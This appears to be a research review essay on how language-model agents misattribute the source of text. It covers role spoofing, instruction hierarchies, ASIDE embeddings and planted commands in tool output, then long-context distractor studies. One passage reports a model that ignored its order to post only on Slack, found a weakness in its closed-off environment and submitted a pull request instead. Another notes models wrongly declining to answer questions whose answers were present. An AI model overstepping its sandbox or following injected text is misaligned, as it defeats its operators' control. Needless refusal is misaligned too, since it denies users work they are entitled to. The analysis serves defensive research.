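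Role markers separate the user's request from the contents of a file an agent opens, but a model may also judge where text came from by how it sounds.

Ye and colleagues looked for this inside the models. They put the same passages of ordinary web text between the markers for each of five roles (system, user, the model's private reasoning, its reply and tool output), then trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal calculations. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only from how the markers changed those calculations.

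The researchers then applied the classifier to a short conversation about gardening. It gave the model's reasoning an average probability of being reasoning of 85% with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the whole conversation was marked as the user's. The classifier, and apparently the model, treated text that sounded like reasoning as reasoning, regardless of how it was marked.

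The same thing happened with users' messages. Across 200 real conversations and four models, the classifier still gave these messages a 76% to 88% probability of coming from the user when the markers labelled them as tool output, and it never put the probability that they were tool output above 20%. In a separate test, agents carried out planted commands more often when the classifier rated the commands as more like a user's text, though a high probability doesn't prove that a model will obey.

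Ye and colleagues conclude that style overrides the markers. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, where they asked models directly who had sent a particular passage. In some conversations only the content pointed to the wrong sender, and in others only the formatting did. Every model often named the wrong sender in both kinds of conversation, but some models relied more on content and others more on formatting.

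They attribute this to ordinary training, which rarely requires a model to learn the reliable method of checking the role after the last genuine marker. In normal conversations, short instructions nearly always come from users, and blocks of structured data from tools. A model that infers the role from style is therefore right almost every time, but it gets the role wrong when a tool returns text that reads like a user's message.

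Documentation often sounds like a user's request. "Then run the tests" could be a line from tidetable's README or an instruction from its developer. If models treat documentation as they treated the text in these experiments, labeling a README "tool output" won't reliably stop its commands from sounding like the user's. Xu and Wu's agents followed instruction files over the code, which suggests that labels have some influence too. Edelman and colleagues' mixed result also fits better if both style and labels matter than if only style does.

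Models also make the reverse error of mistaking a user's words for part of a document. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) asked 20 models to edit a pasted text that had a casual remark from the user directly below it. In one case, the remark was "I barely slept last night", which DeepSeek V4 Pro worked into the edited text as "After a sleepless night, I can't decide whether this approach is justified".

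| Model | Remark below the text | With a blank line between them | With markers around the text | Below the text, with a remark that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.0% | 21.0% | 2.0% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 32.0% | 36.7% | 11.7% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.3% | 32.3% | 3.0% | 64.3% |

The percentages measure how often the remark ended up in the edited text. The error was much more common when the remark resembled its surroundings. Claude Opus 4.8 never included a casual remark in code, but it included 81% of the remarks that looked like code comments. This is somewhat reasonable, since a comment directly below code usually does belong to it. The markers helped 19 of the 20 models, so these models did use an explicit boundary when they had one.

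Adding an instruction to leave out everything beyond the markers reduced Opus's errors to zero. But on one set of 50 Python tasks, 16 of Opus's edited programs were no longer valid Python with this instruction, compared with none when only the markers were used. Half of the 16 were invalid because Opus had copied the marker lines into the code.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

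OpenAI gives tool output the lowest priority, below the user's instructions. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines a rule for conflicts between instructions of different priority.

```
Start with every possible response.
For each source, from the highest rank to the lowest:
  keep only the responses that satisfy its instructions,
  unless that would leave none;
  in that case, ignore the conflicting instructions.
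```

If a user forbids an agent to publish anything, the README's command to upload tidetable no longer applies, because the agent can't obey both. The README's instruction to run `pytest` still applies because it is compatible with the user's order.

Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini to apply this rule. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes its successful responses more likely. Their tasks were simple, such as including a particular word in every response, so that a failure would nearly always mean the model had mishandled the conflict. A second model wrote the lower-ranked messages and kept revising them to make the current version of GPT-5-Mini fail. Some tasks only looked forbidden, to discourage GPT-5-Mini from refusing everything.

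| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 tests of following the ranking | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Conflicts between system and user | 84% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
| Difficult science questions | 83% | 83% |
| Chat responses that beat those of an older model, o1 | 71% | 66% |
| Score for users' preferences | 46% | 40% |

The gains are substantial, and the training also raised the model's score to the maximum on an internal OpenAI test of instructions planted in tool output. The model didn't become worse at science, but it became somewhat less pleasant to use, which Guo and colleagues describe as a slight regression.

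But the ranking applies to whole messages. If tidetable's developer pastes the list of questions below the request to translate it, both have the rank of a user's instruction, and the rule doesn't determine which one to follow. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes giving each instruction its own numbered rank, so a single message can contain several ranks. Someone still has to assign the ranks, which for a README would mean deciding in advance how much authority each section should have.

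### Marking data inside the model

A more radical remedy changes the embeddings themselves. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives every token two embeddings, one for instructions and one for data. The software around the model determines which parts are data, and the model then rotates their embeddings by 90 degrees by swapping the two numbers in each pair and reversing the sign of one.

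```
"install" in the user's request:  ( 3, 1,  2, 5)
"install" in a file:              (-1, 3, -5, 2)
```

Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. The model no longer has to infer from context whether "install" belongs to the request, because the word's embedding differs from the first step. An outsider who edits the file can't prevent the rotation, since it depends on where the text came from and not on its wording.

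The researchers trained several small models on about 52,000 ordinary tasks that contained no attacks, then tested them on SEP. For comparison, they gave the same training to unmodified models, whose prompts also marked which text was instructions and which was data. They also tested ISE, an earlier method that adds a learned set of numbers to each embedding instead of rotating it.

| Model | Separation, unmodified | Separation, ISE | Separation, ASIDE | Utility, unmodified | Utility, ASIDE |
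|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% | 38.8% | 39.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% | 71.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% | 58.9% | 66.3% |

ASIDE improved separation on all six models, by 12 to 44 percentage points, while ISE gave no consistent benefit. There is good evidence that the rotation caused the improvement, because restoring the ordinary embeddings of the questions inside the text, with no other change, made the model answer them almost twice as often.

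With ASIDE, utility on SEP fell from 70.3% to 63.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.0% to 25.3% for Mistral 7B, although Zverev and colleagues say the method doesn't reduce performance. They attribute Mistral's drop to an unreliable measure, because the model's score on a broader test of helpfulness rose slightly. The largest model they tested has only 13 billion parameters, and none of the models worked as an agent. They left conversations with more than one turn for later work.

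### Instructions an agent should follow

These remedies suit an email program that should summarise messages and never follow instructions in them, but an agent reads documentation such as a README to find out what to do.

The companies' own rules leave some room for an agent to act on instructions it finds in a text. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), OpenAI gives tool output no authority by default, while Anthropic's ranking for Claude is explicitly not strict. Even under OpenAI's rule, an agent can run a README's command when the user has asked for an installation, because the authority comes from the user's request and the README only supplies information on how to carry it out. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that a model which ignores all lower-ranked text isn't following instructions robustly, since some of that text may serve the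 user's task.

The same paper recounts an incident at OpenAI in which a model was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed a public repository's instruction to submit them as a pull request, and after about an hour it found a weakness in its closed-off environment that let it do so. The repository's instruction was presumably meant for ordinary contributors. It contradicted the model's orders, so ranking those orders above the repository's text should have been enough for the model to ignore it.

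The FastAPI mistake involved no such contradiction.

| Instruction in the text | What the user wants | Does ranking by source give the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the results as a pull request | Results on Slack and nowhere else | Yes, because the user's order takes priority |
| Say what a group of crows is called | The sentiment of a passage | Not under Guo and colleagues' rule, because the model can do both |
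| `pip install "fastapi[standard]"` | A working copy of FastAPI's source code, with its tests running | No, because nothing in the request forbids the command |
| `pip install -r requirements.txt` | The same | No, although this is the command the agent needs |

The last two commands have the same source and rank, and ASIDE would rotate both. To choose between them, the agent has to know who each one is for. Ranking helps more against hostile READMEs, where a planted command may conflict with what the user would allow, but even there the user has rarely forbidden that specific action in advance.

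DIM-Bench and SEP don't measure this kind of judgement, because the model should never follow the instructions in their texts. A model that never acted on anything in a document could get a perfect separation score and still be useless for installing software. A benchmark for documentation would need texts like tidetable's README, where the right instruction to follow depends on the request.

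## Distracting sentences in long texts: the Context Rot experiments

An agent that understands its task still has to find the right passage in everything it has read. Researchers have mostly studied this with questions instead of instructions. They hide a useful fact in a longer text, sometimes along with sentences that resemble it, and count how often a model answers incorrectly. Chroma tested 18 models this way for *Context Rot* in July 2025. The models became less accurate as the text grew, and adding a single sentence that resembled the useful fact lowered their accuracy further. The best models of autumn 2026 do much better on comparable tests, but answering a question correctly isn't quite the same as choosing the right command.

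### Two early experiments

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school maths problems. In one problem, the model has to calculate how much Maria spends on soap in a year if each $8 bar lasts two months. The correct answer is $48. When the problem included a sentence about a neighbour who buys shampoo every ten months, the model once answered $960 because it mixed up the neighbour's ten months with Maria's purchases.

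The table gives the accuracy of code-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, with three ways of working.

| How the model worked | Original problem | Added sentence on the same subject | Added sentence on another subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 95.0% | 63.1% | 80.7% |
| By splitting the problem into smaller questions | 94.0% | 70.8% | 83.4% |
| By writing a program | 83.0% | 44.1% | 63.5% |

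The scores in the first column are slightly inflated because Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their methods could solve. Almost any change to the wording would probably have lowered them. But this selection can't explain why sentences on the same subject lowered the model's accuracy by another 13 to 19 percentage points. A short instruction to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised overall accuracy with the step-by-step method from 72.4% to 77.8%.

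Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, varied the position of the useful text. They gave models questions people had typed into Google, along with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. One passage contained the answer, and the others were the closest matches a search system found that didn't contain it. The models did best when the right passage came first or last, and worst when it was in the middle.

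GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when it received only the passage containing the answer, and 56.1% when it received no passages. When it received 20 or 30 passages and the one containing the answer was in the worst position, it was less accurate than with no passages.

Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies. The texts were also short, at no more than a few thousand tokens, while some current models accept a million.

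### One fact and four near misses

Chroma used newer models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and much longer texts. The researchers filled each text with essays by the investor Paul Graham or with scientific papers, and inserted one sentence that answered a question. They tried eight lengths, up to the longest text each model could accept, and eleven positions for the sentence. In one experiment, they compared texts with no distractors to texts with one or four.

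The question about the essays was what the best writing advice from a college classmate had been. The correct answer was to write every week.

| Advice in the distractor | Why it isn't the answer |
|---|---|
| Write every day | It came from a college professor |
| Write each essay in five styles | It was the classmate's worst advice |
| Write each essay in three styles | The classmate was from high school |
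| Write each essay in four styles | The writer no longer thinks it was the best |

The first distractor most resembles the mistake with FastAPI's README. It reads, "The best writing tip I received from my college professor was to write everyday." Apart from the advice itself, the only important difference from the sentence with the correct answer is that it says "professor" instead of "classmate". Tidetable's installation commands for users and contributors are just as similar to each other.

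Finding the right section of the README is harder in some ways, however. In Chroma's experiment, the model could check each sentence against the words "college classmate" in the question. A user who asks an agent to repair a rounding bug is unlikely to use the word "contributor", and FastAPI's installation section didn't identify its intended readers. Chroma also chose a right answer that closely matched the question, whereas FastAPI's wrong section, headed "Installation", was arguably a better match than the right one. A separate experiment without distractors suggests that this matters, since accuracy fell faster as the text got longer when the right sentence was less similar to the question. The researchers didn't test a poorly matching answer alongside distractors, which would have been closer to the agent's situation.

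One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it more. Some distractors did more harm than others, and the differences grew as the text got longer. In the most detailed results, which used the writing question with scientific papers as the surrounding text, the high-school classmate's advice did the most harm. When models answered wrongly with all four distractors present, they most often gave either that advice or a classmate's worst advice, assuming the distractors are numbered in the order Chroma lists them.

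It isn't obvious why. The professor's advice seems at least as easy to confuse with the right answer, but models chose it less often. The detail that rules out the high-school classmate comes at the end of the sentence, so a model might accept the advice before reaching that detail. But the advice the writer had since rejected is also ruled out at the end of its sentence, and it wasn't one of the two most common wrong answers. The experiment used only four distractors for each subject, too few to show what makes one more confusing than another. A maintainer who wonders whether agents will mix up two commands would have to test them.

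### Wrong answers and missing answers

When they failed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 often replied that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models gave the most wrong answers and often sounded confident. An agent that reports it can't find an answer might keep searching or ask its user, but one that confidently gives a wrong answer would run the contributor's command for a user's task.

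Models can also fail by being too cautious. Chroma asked the models 306 questions about long chat histories, once with the full history, which averaged about 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. The gap was largest for the Claude models, mainly because they declined to answer. When a user asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and planting some tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history didn't give the dates, although it did. An agent with the same problem might read a project's test instructions and still report that there are none.

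Chroma sells software that finds relevant passages so that a model doesn't have to read everything, which gives it a commercial interest in showing that models do worse on long texts. But it has published its code, and university researchers have also found that accuracy falls as texts get longer.

### Position, order and surroundings

Unlike Liu and colleagues, Chroma found no notable difference between the eleven positions. The newer models may be better, but the tests also differed. Chroma tested position without distractors, whereas Liu and colleagues always placed the right passage among at least nine. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) still found that a 2025 model did somewhat worse when the relevant information was in the middle of a text, but the effect was smaller on easier tasks. Position may therefore matter mainly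 when the right passage is already hard to pick out.

The type of task also matters. When the models in *Context Rot* had to copy a long row of repeated words with one odd word in it, they were most likely to place the odd word correctly if it came early.

Chroma also compared ordinary essays and papers with versions in which it had shuffled all the sentences. All 18 models did better with the shuffled versions, even though a stray sentence about writing advice might seem easier to spot in a coherent text. The researchers suspect that the structure of a text affects how models distribute their attention, but they didn't test this.

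A maintainer can't do much with this finding, because shuffling instructions would make them unusable. An agent has to create a virtual environment before installing packages into it, for example, whereas the questions in *Context Rot* never depended on the order of the text. Still, the result suggests that putting a fact in clear, well-organised prose doesn't automatically make it easier for a model to find.

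A sentence can be harder to find when the surrounding text resembles it. In the Paul Graham essays, models found a sentence about search software more easily than one about writing, which blended in. In the scientific papers, the sentence's subject made almost no difference, so this evidence is mixed. Yang and colleagues got a clearer result with invented biographies. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, scored 7.9% lower at finding a fact about a person among other people's biographies than among essays. On harder tasks that required finding more facts, the gap grew to as much as 88.9%.

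The other biographies were distractors because they gave the same kinds of facts about the wrong people, while the essays were irrelevant. *UNREAL* (2026) likewise found that passages a search had selected as relevant to the question interfered more than an equal number of random passages. A second installation command is probably worse for an agent than a much longer list of sponsors.

### Whether length alone does harm

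A longer text gives a model more to be distracted by, so a fall in accuracy doesn't show whether length or distraction caused it. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by splitting short problems into the information and the question, then putting up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between.

The first experiment used Paul Graham's essays as filler. Llama 3.1, a small model with 8 billion parameters, could still find what it needed, copying out the information and the question exactly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, but its accuracy on them fell by about 24 percentage points.

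Next, Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank spaces, which contain very little to distract a model. In one problem, *x1* is 100, *x2* equals *x1* and *x3* is *x2* + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model correctly calculated that *x2* was 100. Three lines later, it wrote that *x2* was unknown and stopped without solving the problem.

Finally, they masked the filler so that the model's attention skipped it. The model now had the same text as in the short version, except that its internal numbering placed the information and the question thousands of positions apart.

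| Task | Llama 3.1, no filler | Llama 3.1, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral 7B, no filler | Mistral 7B, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers from a list of 50 | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School maths | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| General knowledge | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Writing short programs | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

The models couldn't attend to the masked filler, so it couldn't have distracted them. Distance alone must have caused these losses. Du and colleagues suggest that training accustoms models to some distances more than others.

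This result calls for caution because masking is an unnatural condition. Llama's score for writing programs fell by 50 points with masked filler but only 19 with visible spaces, which is odd if masking only removes a distraction. The experiment also tests the distance between the information and the question more directly than it tests the length of the input. When Du and colleagues put the information right next to the question, with the spaces before both, accuracy still fell by up to 20 points, but the models could see the spaces in that version.

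Larger models were less affected. Du and colleagues couldn't mask text inside commercial models, so they tested those only with spaces. At 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o made no mistakes adding numbers and lost between 1 and 7 points on the other tasks. Gemini 2.0 scored 6 points higher on school maths. The results for Claude are less reliable because the published figures for two tasks are identical at every length, which is probably a copying error.

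Both length and distraction can therefore lower accuracy, at least in small models. In *Context Rot*, adding a distractor lowered accuracy in texts of the same length, so length can't explain that loss. In the masking experiment, accuracy fell even with nothing to distract the model.

As a remedy, Du and colleagues had the model copy out the relevant information, then solve the problem in a new, short prompt containing only that information. When the original prompt included about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy at school maths from 35.5% to 66.7%. Installamatic did something similar when it wrote a Dockerfile from its own summary of the documentation. But the method works only if the model copies the right passage. A summary containing FastAPI's installation command for users, for example, would make that wrong command easier to follow.

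### Shortening a text without losing the answer

*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) shows that many tests of whether shortening long texts reduces errors can't give a clear answer, because researchers cut from the middle of a text without checking what is there.

BABILong, one of the benchmarks in the study, scatters simple statements through the text of old books. The statements describe people and objects moving between rooms, and the model has to work out where someone or something is. Arjmandi shortened 240 such texts in two ways. The careless method removed the middle of the text, whatever it contained. The careful method removed only text from the books and kept every added statement.

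| Model | Whole text | A quarter kept, careless cut | A quarter kept, careful cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6% | 5.8% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 15.8% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.7% | 28.3% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.1% | 30.8% | 95.0% |

Models did much worse after the careless cuts because those cuts removed information they needed, so the drop doesn't show that shorter texts make models worse. The careless cuts left all the statements intact in only 0.8% of cases, though this figure slightly exaggerates the damage because a question doesn't need every statement. The careful cut significantly helped the two weaker models and made no clear difference to Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

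Arjmandi calls the removed text "distractors", but most of it was irrelevant content, such as paragraphs from a novel, which are hard to mistake for a statement about where Mary went. The careful cut kept all the statements about other people, which could be mistaken for one. The experiment therefore shows that removing irrelevant content helps stronger models only a little. It doesn't test whether removing real distractors, such as a second installation command, would help.

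Arjmandi explains the Opus 4.7 result by saying the model was already doing as well as it could. That makes sense for GPT-5.5, which scored 92%, but less so for Opus 4.7, which scored 72%. On one harder type of question, Opus 4.7 answered 90% correctly with no text from the books and 40% with about 32,000 tokens of it. Removing three-quarters of the longer texts left its score at 35%. Each group had only 20 questions, but the book text seems to have lowered accuracy, and removing most of it didn't help. Perhaps a few thousand tokens are enough to have this effect.

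Even careful cutting can lower a model's score. On a benchmark of long conversations, Sonnet 4.6 lost 11 points after the text was cut, although every passage it needed was still there. Arjmandi suspects that the surrounding conversation had helped the model in a way the definition of needed text didn't capture.

The same problem is harder for people shortening documentation. Arjmandi knew each question before deciding what to remove, but tidetable's maintainers don't know what task the next agent will have.

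The software around an agent also shortens text when it summarises a long session. According to OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, such summaries can leave out details about why an earlier repair failed. With GPT-6 Astra, Codex can instead keep notes and search the older text for anything they lack. This is safer than either of Arjmandi's cuts because a wrong guess about what matters can be corrected later.

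### Long-context scores in autumn 2026

The most useful recent scores come from MRCR v2, because its distractors are almost as similar to the right answer as possible. In a long conversation, the user makes the same request several times, such as asking for a poem about the tide, and gets a different response each time. The model then has to reproduce a particular response, such as the third. In the version with eight identical requests, the other seven responses are distractors.

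Scores have risen fast, though not steadily. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* gives scores for two Claude models. The website allthings.how, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the next version, Opus 4.7, did much worse than Opus 4.6, although it was better at programming.

| Source | Model | Length in tokens | MRCR v2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 million | 18.5% |
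| The Decoder | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% |
| allthings.how | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 million | 32.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, commented that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting problems with long texts. That seems right for this kind of task. A model that can pick out one of eight answers to the same request in a text as long as several novels would probably have little trouble distinguishing the professor from the classmate.

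Length also mattered less in *GraphNIAH* (2026), which tests reasoning about networks of connected items hidden in long texts. Between 200,000 and 922,000 tokens, GPT-5.6-Luna's score stayed between 38% and 44%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 71% to 60%, a drop that wasn't statistically significant. The type of filler (essays, code or encyclopedia articles) had no clear effect either. GPT-5.6-Luna failed most of the time at every length, so its main difficulty was probably the reasoning.

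But a model can score well on long-context tests and still be misled by distractors. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model whose scores on standard long-context tests improved after extra training on long texts. When factual questions came with documents on related subjects that didn't contain the answer, its scores were 30% to 40% lower than when it got the questions alone. GPT-3.5-Turbo similarly did worse with the wrong passages than with no passages in 2023. Training the AliceAI model on examples with unhelpful documents reduced its loss to 10%, so developers can teach a model to ignore such text, but general training on long texts didn't teach it to do so.

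### From answering questions to taking actions

These experiments show that a model can have the right passage in its context and still use the wrong one, even when nobody has planted an instruction and every sentence is accurate. They don't show how often an agent will run the wrong command.

Length probably doesn't explain the FastAPI failure. In *Context Rot*, most models did well on short texts even when the right sentence didn't closely match the question. Installamatic loaded READMEs one section at a time, so it had little text to search through. Length should matter more late in a long session, when a lot of text separates the agent's current work from a README it opened at its second step.

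MRCR v2 also gives the model an exact rule for choosing, such as picking the third poem, while an agent has to work out the rule for itself. The instruction "repair the rounding bug" doesn't say to prefer a command with `-e` and `[test]` in it, so the agent has to know why a contributor would need them. A model could score 100% on MRCR v2 without knowing this.

*Context Rot* marks each wrong answer as wrong, but an agent that runs a wrong command can recover if the command produces an error, as Claude Code did in pyflow. Some wrong commands produce no error, though, and an agent makes many choices in one session. If it chose correctly 98% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would have about a one in three chance of making at least one mistake in twenty choices.

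Some tests come closer to action. In one used by *Weighted State Souping for Efficient Long-Context Retrieval* (2026), the model has to write the right tool call for a user's request, and the distractors are descriptions of other tools. This is quite like choosing between two commands in a README, but the test ends with the call, so the model never receives its result.

GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% at finding the right passage among seven near-copies in up to a million tokens, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks. Many of those tasks are presumably hard for reasons unrelated to distractors. This also makes it difficult to predict an agent's behaviour from a reading test, because a model that always found the right passage could still fail most of its work.

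## How a few misleading passages draw attention from the right one

Tests such as Chroma's show how often a model uses the wrong passage, but not why. One explanation is that passages compete for the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each piece of earlier text influences the next token. If so, the first few distractors should cause most of the loss in accuracy. Experiments with long texts found roughly this pattern, and blocking some of the models' attention to irrelevant text restored part of the lost accuracy. But the explanation is far from proved, and the effect probably matters less in a short README than in a text of 100,000 tokens.

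### How attention weights work

Each time a model produces a token, it compares its current position with every earlier token and gives each one a score. A formula called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the model combines information from the earlier tokens in proportion to their weights. It does this many times, in units called attention heads, each with its own scores. Llama 3 8B, for example, has 32 layers with 32 heads each.

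The arithmetic is easier to follow with a single head and one score for each passage.

```
weight of the right passage
  = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all passages
  = 1 / (1 + sum of e^(-lead) over all distractors)

e    = 2.718...
lead = score of the right passage - score of the distractor
```

Suppose the right passage scores 5 points higher than each easy distractor and 1 point higher than each hard one, and there are always 100 distractors. This example and its scores are invented.

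| Hard distractors | Easy distractors | Weight of the right passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1/(1 + 100e^-5) = 0.60 |
| 1 | 99 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 95 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.03 |

A hard distractor adds 0.37 to the denominator, about 55 times as much as an easy one. Replacing the first easy distractor with a hard one raises the denominator from 1.67 to 2.03, which cuts the right passage's weight by 11 percentage points. The hundredth replacement adds just as much, but the weight hardly changes because the denominator is already about 37. The first ten replacements account for 71% of the total loss.

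Even with ten hard distractors, the right passage gets more weight than any other passage (0.19, compared with 0.07 for each hard distractor). A model that used only the highest-scoring passage would therefore use the right one. But softmax mixes all the passages by weight, and the ten hard distractors together make up 70% of the mixture.

### Accuracy as distractors replace filler

In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) tested whether accuracy follows the same curve. Each prompt contained a question, the passage or passages needed to answer it, and enough other text to reach a fixed length between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. Hard distractors in this other text were Wikipedia passages that a keyword search had found for the question but that didn't contain the answer. The rest was either a few repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky or random Wikipedia passages. They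 raised the share of hard distractors from 0% to 100% in steps, with 200 questions at each step, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

The experiments used four collections of questions. The results below are for Natural Questions, which contains questions people had typed into Google, at 128,000 tokens with the repeated sentences as filler.

| Model | No hard distractors | 1% hard | 10% hard | 100% hard | Share of the loss in the first 10% |
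|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.5% | 35.0% | 29.0% | 23.0% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0% | 69.0% | 45.5% | 32.5% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.0% | 85.5% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 58% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 91.5% | 88.0% | 84.5% | 77.5% | 50% |

If every hard distractor did the same harm, the last column would be 10% throughout. (The paper's text gives 58% as the figure for Qwen2.5, but according to its own detailed results that is Llama 3.1's.)

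Qwen3-Next, the strongest model, lost the least accuracy, and the first hard distractors didn't always cause as much of its loss. On PopQA, a collection of factual questions, its accuracy fell from 98% to 94% when 10% of the distractors were hard and to 80% when all were, so only 22% of the loss came from that first 10%. With 200 questions, a four-point change could be partly chance.

In a prompt of 128,000 tokens, "the first 10%" means about 100 hard distractors, since each passage had 100 to 150 tokens and the prompt contained about 1,000 of them. Llama 3.1 8B lost only 1.5 points when there were about ten. At 4,000 tokens, which is closer to the length of a README, its accuracy didn't fall when three of the roughly thirty passages were hard (89.5%, compared with 89.0% with none), and it was still 82.5% when all of them were.

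Irrelevant content also lowered accuracy, but mainly in the weaker models. Replacing the repeated sentences with random Wikipedia passages, with no hard distractors, lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy on Natural Questions from 68.0% to 44.5% and left Qwen3-Next's unchanged at 91.5%. One of the published results with random passages is probably a copying error. It gives Qwen2.5 91.0% on PopQA at 128,000 tokens, although the model scored 74.5% at half that length and 41.0% when 1% of the distractors were hard. If so, the drop from 91.0% to 41.0%, one of the steepest in the study, isn't real.

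### Measured scores and the 76% figure

In the paper's opening illustration, attention on the right document falls by 76% when 10 of 100 distractors become hard. The figure appears to be calculated from example scores, not measured. The right document scores 9, each hard distractor 8 and each easy one 1. The softmax formula then gives the right document a weight of 0.97 before the change and 0.21 after it, a drop of 76 percentage points.

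Gao and colleagues measured the scores inside Llama 3.1 8B, but only in retrieval heads, the 1% to 2% of heads that gave the right passage the most attention. There is good reason to focus on such heads. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) found that switching off the top retrieval heads in a version of Llama 2 made the model much worse at finding a sentence hidden in a long text. Switching off random other heads had no such effect.

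In Llama 3.1's retrieval heads, the right passage's attention logits were 7 to 10 higher than the repeated filler's, but only 2 to 3 higher than the hard distractors'. On average, a hard-distractor token therefore added about 340 times as much to the softmax sum as a filler token. This supports the idea that hard distractors compete for attention much more strongly than easy ones.

But the measured scores imply a much larger effect on attention than on accuracy. The second column below is a rough calculation assuming 1,000 passages and leads of 8.5 and 2.5, the middle of the measured ranges.

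| Share of hard distractors | Calculated weight of the right passage | Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.83 | 87.0% |
| 1% | 0.49 | 85.5% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 72.5% |
| 100% | 0.01 | 62.0% |

The calculated weight falls almost to zero, but the model still answers most of the questions. It may need very little attention on the right passage, or it may have learned some answers in training, as GPT-3.5-Turbo had in *Lost in the Middle*. The calculation also gives every token in a passage an average score, whereas a few high-scoring words may matter most. Attention on the right passage isn't a direct measure of whether the model will use it.

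Gao and colleagues also tried to reduce the competition for attention by dividing all the attention scores by 0.9. This widens the gaps between scores, so the right passage should receive more weight. But accuracy fell, whatever the share of hard distractors. They argue that the change disrupted a model trained with ordinary scores, which is plausible. Still, this was their only intervention on attention itself, and it didn't have the effect the theory seemed to predict.

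### Why filtering recovers little

If the first few hard distractors cause most of the drop in accuracy, removing half of a large number shouldn't help much. Gao and colleagues tested this with prompts of 131,000 tokens. In one version, 80% of the distractors were hard, and the researchers gradually removed hard ones. In the other, 80% were random Wikipedia passages, and the researchers gradually removed those. Shortening the prompt to 47,000 tokens raised accuracy by nearly the same amount in both versions, so most of the gain came from having less text. Removing hard distractors worked better only in the last step, down to 27,000 tokens.

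At 47,000 tokens, however, the two versions had become quite similar, with 44% and 56% hard distractors. At the next step, the shares were 3% and 97%. The experiment therefore shows only that the share of hard distractors must fall somewhere below 44% before filtering them out becomes worthwhile.

Gao and colleagues conclude that keeping hard distractors out of the context is better than filtering them afterwards. They recommend favouring precision over recall when searching, which means missing some useful passages in order to avoid misleading ones. This is risky advice for an agent that needs one particular command. If the search misses the file that lists the test tools, the agent can't install them, even if nothing in its context is misleading.

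Filtering also suits a README better than a prompt with hundreds of distractors. Removing the incorrect one of tidetable's two installation commands leaves no hard distractors, but it is difficult to know which command is incorrect.

### The highest score among many

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, September 2026) offers a related explanation. It depends on the single highest-scoring distractor, whereas Gao and colleagues' account depends on the combined weight of all the distractors. The tallest person in a crowd of 1,000 is likely to be taller than the tallest in a crowd of ten, even if the average height is the same. Similarly, a longer text is more likely to contain a distractor that happens to score as high as the right passage.

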